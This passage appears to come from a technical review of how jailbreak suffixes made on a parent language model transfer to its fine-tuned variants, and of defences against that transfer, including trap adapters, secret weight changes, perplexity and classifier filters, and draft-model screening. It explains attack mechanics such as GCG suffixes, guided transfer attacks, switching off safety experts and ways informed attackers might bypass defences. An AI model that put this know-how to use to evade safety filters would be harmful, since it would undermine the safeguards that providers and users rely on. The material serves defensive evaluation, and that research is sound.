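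The margin in this example depends only on the parent, so the parent's activations should help predict which suffixes will work on a variant. Tan and colleagues tested a similar idea with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. They made jailbreak prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat, tried them on five fine-tuned variants, and recorded which prompts worked on both the parent and each variant. They trained probes on the parent's activations, using the results from four variants, and tested them on the fifth.

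The probes became more accurate in deeper layers and levelled off at about 75% or slightly higher from around layer 15. They did about as well when the fifth variant was the only one trained on school maths. Tan and colleagues conclude that the parent already encodes whether a prompt will transfer. They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning preserves the parts of the activation space that matter for safety, so a prompt that avoids those parts in the parent also avoids them in a variant.

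Whether 75% supports this explanation depends on how many of the prompts transferred. The table below uses rates from the plain-suffix test on the same parent, where 47% of suffixes worked on the parent and 25% worked on both models. The rates in the probes' own data may have been different.

| Prompts in the test | Share that transfer | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
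| Equal numbers that do and don't transfer | 50% | 50% |
| Only prompts that work on the parent | 53% | 53% |
| All prompts | 25% | 75% |

In the first two cases, 75% would be well above chance. In the third, a probe could reach 75% by always predicting failure. The paper's description supports either reading. It introduces the predictor as a tool for prompts that already jailbreak the parent, but its formal definition also counts prompts that fail on the parent as not transferring.

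If the test did include those failures, a probe could reach 78% accuracy without any information about transfer. By detecting only whether a prompt works on the parent, it would be right about the 53% of prompts that fail there and the 25% that work on both models.

The rise in accuracy with depth is some evidence that the probes did more than give the same answer every time, since a constant answer would score the same at every layer. But accuracy may also rise because success on the parent is easier to detect in deeper layers. A clearer test would use only prompts that work on the parent and report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on prompts that transfer and the accuracy on those that don't. A probe that always gives the same answer would then score 50%, however many of the prompts transfer.

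The test should also use requests that were not in the probe's training data. A prompt that works on four variants will often work on the fifth, so a probe could do well on an unseen variant by memorising which prompts work.

### Routing or representations?

The routing explanation and the representation explanation agree on much of the evidence from mixture-of-experts models. They differ more clearly elsewhere.

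| Observation | Shared routing | Shared representations |
|---|---|---|
| Suffixes transfer from dense parents to their variants | Can't explain it | Expected |
| GCG suffixes keep as much of their effect on mixture-of-experts variants as an attack on the router does | Not expected | Expected |
| Imitation training increases transfer between dense models | Can't explain it | Expected |
| Switching off selected experts makes the Qwen1.5 chat model comply | Expected | Possible, if those experts help to produce refusals |
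| Hunyuan's routing weight on safety experts rises before a successful answer | Not expected | Possible |
| Suffixes from other fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B fail on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Doesn't apply | Not expected if similarity on harmless text is enough |

The representation explanation covers more of these results, partly because it is vaguer. "Similar representations" can mean similar neighbours, similar coordinates or a similar refusal direction, and almost any successful transfer is compatible with at least one of these. The routing explanation is easier to disprove because it specifies a particular component.

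Mathematically, routing is a special case of the linear condition above. Suppose that, in the router's matrix, a safety expert has row a and the expert that might replace it has row b. With the suffix, the replacement scores higher when

(a − b) · (h + s) < 0.

This condition has the same form as the one for compliance, with a − b replacing w and a threshold of zero. Siblings with matching activations and router weights therefore route the same way, but siblings with different activations can also do so.

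Routing could still be the step that turns a shifted activation into a harmful answer. Both explanations would then be correct for mixture-of-experts models, with the representation explanation describing an earlier stage of the same process. The explanations make different predictions for a sibling that kept its parent's routing for requests with the suffix but had a different refusal direction. The suffix would still work on that sibling under the routing explanation, but would often fail under the representation explanation. The two Qwen3 siblings and notux would be good models to examine, since they differ widely in how much of the suffix's effect they kept.

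## What can the makers of adapted models do about it?

Makers of adapted models can block most transferred suffixes, but the best defences have been tested only lightly against attackers who know about them. A small defensive adapter cut the success rate of suffixes developed against the parent to zero on three models. Secretly changing the parent's weights before fine-tuning cut a stronger attack's success rate from about 76% to 26%. Filtering incoming requests requires no retraining, and a good filter did at least as well as the adapter against direct attacks, but it requires running a second large model.

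### Training the variant to resist

The adapter is the defence behind the near-zero transfer reported in *Snare*. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *TrapSuffix*, the first version of that study. They chose 100 tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text, which they call traps, and then trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B. The training steers automatic suffix searches towards traps, but makes suffixes containing them unlikely to produce a harmful answer. It also teaches the model to respond to such suffixes with harmless text that isn't a refusal, because some searches stop once the model no longer refuses. If a suffix still succeeds, it should contain a trap that the provider can look for.

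The transfer test used an attack that had succeeded on 38% to 89% of requests against the undefended models. Suffixes made on those models never succeeded once the adapter was added. The search worked on many requests at once, so these suffixes were probably universal.

A likely explanation for this result is that the training also changes how the model responds to random suffixes. It makes a harmful answer less likely after a suffix with a trap, and even less likely after a random suffix without one. Training for both should make the model resist almost any odd string after a harmful request. The traps themselves can't explain the result, because they mislead a search that runs on the defended model, and these suffixes came from a search on the original.

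That explanation is an inference from the training objective, but one of the study's tests fits it. Du and colleagues removed the four trap-related parts of the training one or two at a time, and attacks still failed on all 25 requests each time. Training an adapter for as long without any traps would show whether the traps contribute to the protection.

The zero is consistent with the finding that attacks persist under ordinary LoRA. Tan and colleagues used adapters of the same rank on the same attention matrices, but trained them on general instructions, which didn't train the model to resist suffixes. The attacks also differed, and Du and colleagues did not try the guided attack from *One Leak Away* on their adapters.

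Du and colleagues also ran five attacks directly on the defended models and report an average success rate of about 1%, compared with 53% without the defence. (Their abstract says "below 0.01%", apparently because they added a percent sign to the fraction 0.01.) But they counted a jailbreak as a failure if its suffix contained a trap. If every harmful answer is counted as a success, the attacks succeeded 124 times in 1,500 attempts, or about 8%. The attack from the transfer test produced 91 of those successes, so it worked on 30% of requests when the search ran on the defended model.

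The same counting rule probably doesn't explain the zero in the transfer test. In a separate test of 25 requests, none of the suffixes made on an undefended model contained a trap.

Tracing is useful only to a provider who checks for traps before releasing the answer. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer still gets the harmful text. The check may also flag innocent users, because a single trap anywhere in the prompt can trigger it. The calibration that Du and colleagues describe would allow false alarms on up to a fifth of ordinary prompts.

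Two kinds of informed attacker, both using GCG on Qwen, failed to break the defence. One knew all 100 traps and avoided them, and the other also searched for longer. But the first test used only 25 requests, and even without the defence, GCG had succeeded on just 28% of requests. Another attack in the same study had succeeded on 94%, so it would have been a harder test. The harmful requests for training and testing also came from the same set of 100, so the defence may work less well on new requests.

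The defence reduced usefulness only slightly on most benchmarks. Qwen lost 4.2 points on a set of science questions and Vicuna lost 4.2 on a test of general knowledge, while Llama gained 6.2 on the science questions. These benchmarks don't measure whether the models now refuse harmless requests. Makers of adapted models would also need to combine the defence with their own task data, which Du and colleagues suggest but did not test.

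### Changing the parent before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues tried six existing defences against their guided attack before proposing their own. Without a defence, the attack's TSR averaged 75.9% over the eight model families. Two defences that add safety instructions or sample refusals to the prompt lowered it only to about 70%. Adding 1,000 harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered it to 65%. Circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text, lowered it the most, to 59%.

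Their own defence lowered the average to 26%. On the four families in their main comparison, the TSR fell from 67.2–89.0% to 18.2–31.2%. Plain suffixes do about as well on undefended variants, so the defence removes most of the guided attack's advantage but doesn't stop transfer.

In this defence, the maker changes a copy of the parent's weights in a secret way that leaves its answers the same, then fine-tunes that copy. An attacker who downloads the public parent has a model that behaves like the altered copy but has different weights.

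One part of the change reorders the hidden units in each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. If the block computes

W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and P is a matrix that shuffles the hidden units, the maker replaces W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. The second matrix undoes the shuffle, so the output is the same.

The other part rescales numbers inside the attention layers. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys by multiplying them. If the maker multiplies a query entry by 4 and divides the matching key entry by 4, their product doesn't change. The maker does the same with the value vectors, which carry the information, and the output weights applied to them. The secret key consists of all the shuffles and scaling factors.

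Before fine-tuning, the altered model answers every prompt as its parent does, so every suffix that works on the parent also works on it. The activations passed from one layer to the next are also the same, and only the numbers inside each block have changed. Tan and colleagues say that the altered model works in a different representational basis, which stops attackers from exploiting the parent's weaknesses directly, but this can't be the whole explanation.

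The protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning, and shuffling the hidden units probably contributes nothing to it. Standard training methods treat hidden units alike, whatever their order, so training a shuffled model on the same data in the same sequence should produce a shuffled copy of the ordinary variant, apart from small rounding differences.

Rescaling does affect training. Take one value weight v and one output weight o, whose combined effect is v × o. If g is the slope of the training error with respect to that product and η is the learning rate, one small step of plain gradient descent changes the product by about

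−ηg(v² + o²).

With v = o = 1, the bracket equals 2. If the maker multiplies v by 10 and divides o by 10, the product is still 1, but the bracket becomes 100.01, so the same step has about fifty times the effect. With Adam, a common training method whose steps depend much less on the size of the slope, the effect would be about five times as large. Fine-tuning the altered model can then give a quite different result from fine-tuning the original.

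This explanation is also an inference, because Tan and colleagues report results only for the two operations together. It implies that makers get very little protection from very light fine-tuning. It also has to be consistent with their earlier finding that changing the learning rate made no systematic difference to the TSR on one model. Uneven changes across the attention layers might reduce transfer even though a uniform change doesn't. Testing each operation alone would settle much of this, and the explanation would be wrong if reordering by itself reduced transfer.

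To test whether an attacker could guess the key, Tan and colleagues applied random keys to three parents, fine-tuned the resulting models and used them to make new attack prompts. The best of ten guesses gave an average TSR of 29.9%, compared with about 25% when the attacker didn't guess. Each guess took around 12 hours of GPU time. But guessing at random is a weak strategy, especially if only the scaling matters and not the shuffles. In a harder test, the attacker would look for prompts that work across many differently scaled copies.

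The defence also depends on keeping the variant's weights private. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the protected weights could work out an approximate key. The defence therefore suits a company that offers its variant only as a service, and would be of little use for a model whose weights are published, such as notux.

The method adds no work once the model is running, and it seems to reduce usefulness only slightly. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, accuracy on school maths problems was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without. The share of generated code with valid syntax fell by three or four points on two coding datasets. The attack tests used only the guided method with a separate prompt for each request, so the defence's effect on universal suffixes is unknown.

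### Filtering what comes in

Makers can also leave the model alone and inspect the requests. The cheapest check uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)).

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 150, the perplexity would be 150. Gibberish usually has a far higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter can reject any text above a chosen limit.

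In Du and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter reduced the average success of GCG suffixes from 35% to 5% but had no effect on AutoDAN's readable prompts. Against the attack used in their transfer test, the filter lowered success from 81% to 1% on Vicuna but only from 89% to 83% on Qwen. Tan and colleagues found that a perplexity filter blocked none of the prompts from their guided attack, which read fairly naturally. A perplexity filter is still worth having against gibberish suffixes, but it gives attackers a reason to switch to readable ones.

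A perplexity filter also blocks some harmless prompts. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, found that one rejected 12% of them, compared with 2% for the classifier Llama Guard 2.

Classifiers that screen requests before they reach the model vary widely in quality. Across Du and colleagues' five attacks, an older version of Llama Guard reduced the average success rate only from 53% to 26%. WildGuard reduced it to under 1%, even without counting traced jailbreaks as failures. But it added 2.3 seconds per request and 29 gigabytes of memory, while the defensive adapter needed 16 megabytes and almost no extra time.

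A classifier has more information if it reads the answer as well as the request, but the large model must then write the answer first. Cai and colleagues avoid this by having a tiny model write 20 draft answers. Llama Guard 2 checks each draft together with the request, and the system blocks the request if more than 15% of the drafts are flagged as unsafe. The user never sees the drafts, so their quality hardly matters.

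The tests covered GCG, AutoDAN and a third attack, with target models of up to 72 billion weights and draft models of about 130 million. With the better of two draft models, 32% fewer GCG and AutoDAN attacks got through on average than when Llama Guard 2 checked only the request. The reduction was 57% for GCG but only 8% for AutoDAN. Compared with checking the large model's own answer, the average reduction was 17%, but the results varied so much that using drafts probably did worse in some settings. Detection took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the full answer took over five minutes in the slowest case. The system wrongly blocked 2% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 alone.

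Cai and colleagues present this as a use of transfer, because a jailbreak made for a large model often works on a small one too. But some of the detection may have a simpler cause. OPT-125M, the better draft model, has no safety training, so it may continue a harmful request in a harmful way whether or not the suffix affects it. That is fine for a filter, but it makes the results unclear as evidence of transfer. Testing the harmful requests without suffixes would distinguish the two explanations.

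For sibling models, the obvious draft model is the parent. In the earlier tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and its variants, about 95% of the suffixes that worked on a variant also worked on the parent. A maker could have the parent write a short draft and pass the request to the variant only if a classifier judges the draft safe. An attacker would then need a prompt that works on the variant but fails on the parent, which is hard to find without access to the variant. Running a second model of the same size takes a lot of compute, and Cai and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

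Cai and colleagues argue that attackers would struggle to fool the draft model and the target at once because the two split text into different tokens. This argument is less reassuring if the draft model is the parent, which normally uses the same tokens as its variants. The protection would then depend on keeping attackers from using the variant to search for suffixes.

### Watching or spreading the routing

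Makers of mixture-of-experts models can also see which experts handle each request. Xu and Belguith propose auditing this routing for signs of an attack, but they did not test the idea. An alarm triggered by a drop in the use of safety experts would probably have missed their successful attacks on Hunyuan, because the routing weight on those experts didn't fall before the answer.

False alarms could be as big a problem. Because routing follows the topic closely, harmless fiction might look more suspicious than a gibberish suffix that works. A fair test of routing audits would include long, unusual but harmless prompts and measure how much the audit adds to an ordinary classifier.

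Makers could instead train the model so that its refusals depend on more of its experts. The case for this is indirect. Switching off selected experts stopped the Qwen1.5 chat model from refusing most harmful requests, so refusals that depend on more experts should be harder to disable that way. But the model might not be much harder to jailbreak with a suffix, because GCG suffixes worked well on the Qwen model while hardly changing Fei and colleagues' routing score.

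Spreading refusals across experts could also make the model less useful, because the experts would have less room to specialise. To test the idea, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same safety data but discourage concentrated refusals in only one. They could then try the parent's suffixes on both copies and compare how well the copies perform ordinary tasks.

### How the defences compare

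The table below uses the most direct figures available. The attacks and requests differ between studies, so the success rates don't give a ranking.

| Defence | Attack success, without → with | Effect on ordinary use | Running cost | Test with an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive adapter (Du and colleagues) | Parent's suffixes: 38–89% on the parents, 0% with the adapter. Direct attacks: 53% → 8%, or 1% without traced jailbreaks | Between 6 points better and 4 points worse on most benchmarks | 16 MB of memory | No successes in 25 requests, using a fairly weak attack |
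| Secret change to the parent (Tan and colleagues) | Guided attack from the parent: 76% → 26% | Little change in maths, 3–4 points less valid code | None | About 30% for the best of ten random guesses |
| Perplexity filter | Direct attacks: 53% → 36% (Du and colleagues). Guided attack: no change (Tan and colleagues) | Blocks 12% of harmless prompts (Cai and colleagues) | 0.09 seconds (Du and colleagues) | Readable prompts get through |
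| WildGuard on the request (Du and colleagues) | Direct attacks: 53% → under 1% | No figure | 2.3 seconds and 29 GB | No figure |
| Small draft model (Cai and colleagues) | 32% fewer missed attacks than with a classifier on the request alone | Blocks 2% of harmless prompts | 0.4–1.4 seconds | Argument from differing tokens |

Only the first two defences have results for suffixes or prompts made on a parent and used unchanged on its variant. The exception is the perplexity filter, which failed against the guided attack. For a maker who runs the model as a service, a strong request classifier is the easiest defence to start with, and it can work alongside either of the other two. A maker who publishes the weights can't rely on filters, because users can remove them. Users can also remove an adapter that is published separately, so the maker would have to merge it into the weights.

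### What to measure before release

Makers of adapted models can run tests that an outside attacker can't, because they have both the parent and the variant. They can make several universal suffixes on the parent, try them unchanged on the variant, and then search for suffixes on the variant directly. If the parent's suffixes do nearly as well as the direct search, anyone who can download the parent can attack the variant nearly as well as someone who has the variant itself. If both do badly, the variant is probably robust to that kind of search. The tests should also include a readable attack, since a variant that resists gibberish may still fail against a role-play prompt.

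The no-suffix, random-suffix and unrelated-model controls are as important for makers of adapted models as for researchers, because they can reveal whether fine-tuning has weakened refusals in general. If it has, blocking the parent model's suffixes won't be enough.

It makes sense to run every test twice, once on the bare model and once on the finished product with its system prompt and filters. The first result shows what happens if a filter fails. The maker should count every harmful answer, even if the system could trace the suffix afterwards, and every harmless request the product refuses. The harmless requests should resemble what customers will send. A coding assistant, for example, will receive error logs and encoded text that a perplexity filter may mistake for an attack.

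The tests also need enough requests to support a claim of safety. If an attack fails on all n requests, the highest true success rate still compatible with that result at the usual 95% level is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is about 11% for 25 requests and about 1% for 300, assuming that the test requests resemble the ones attackers will use and were not used to train the defence.

Testers should know how the defence works and have time to design attacks that try to bypass it. The maker should also repeat the tests after any further fine-tuning, because training on new task data could weaken a defensive adapter without visibly changing how the model answers plain requests.
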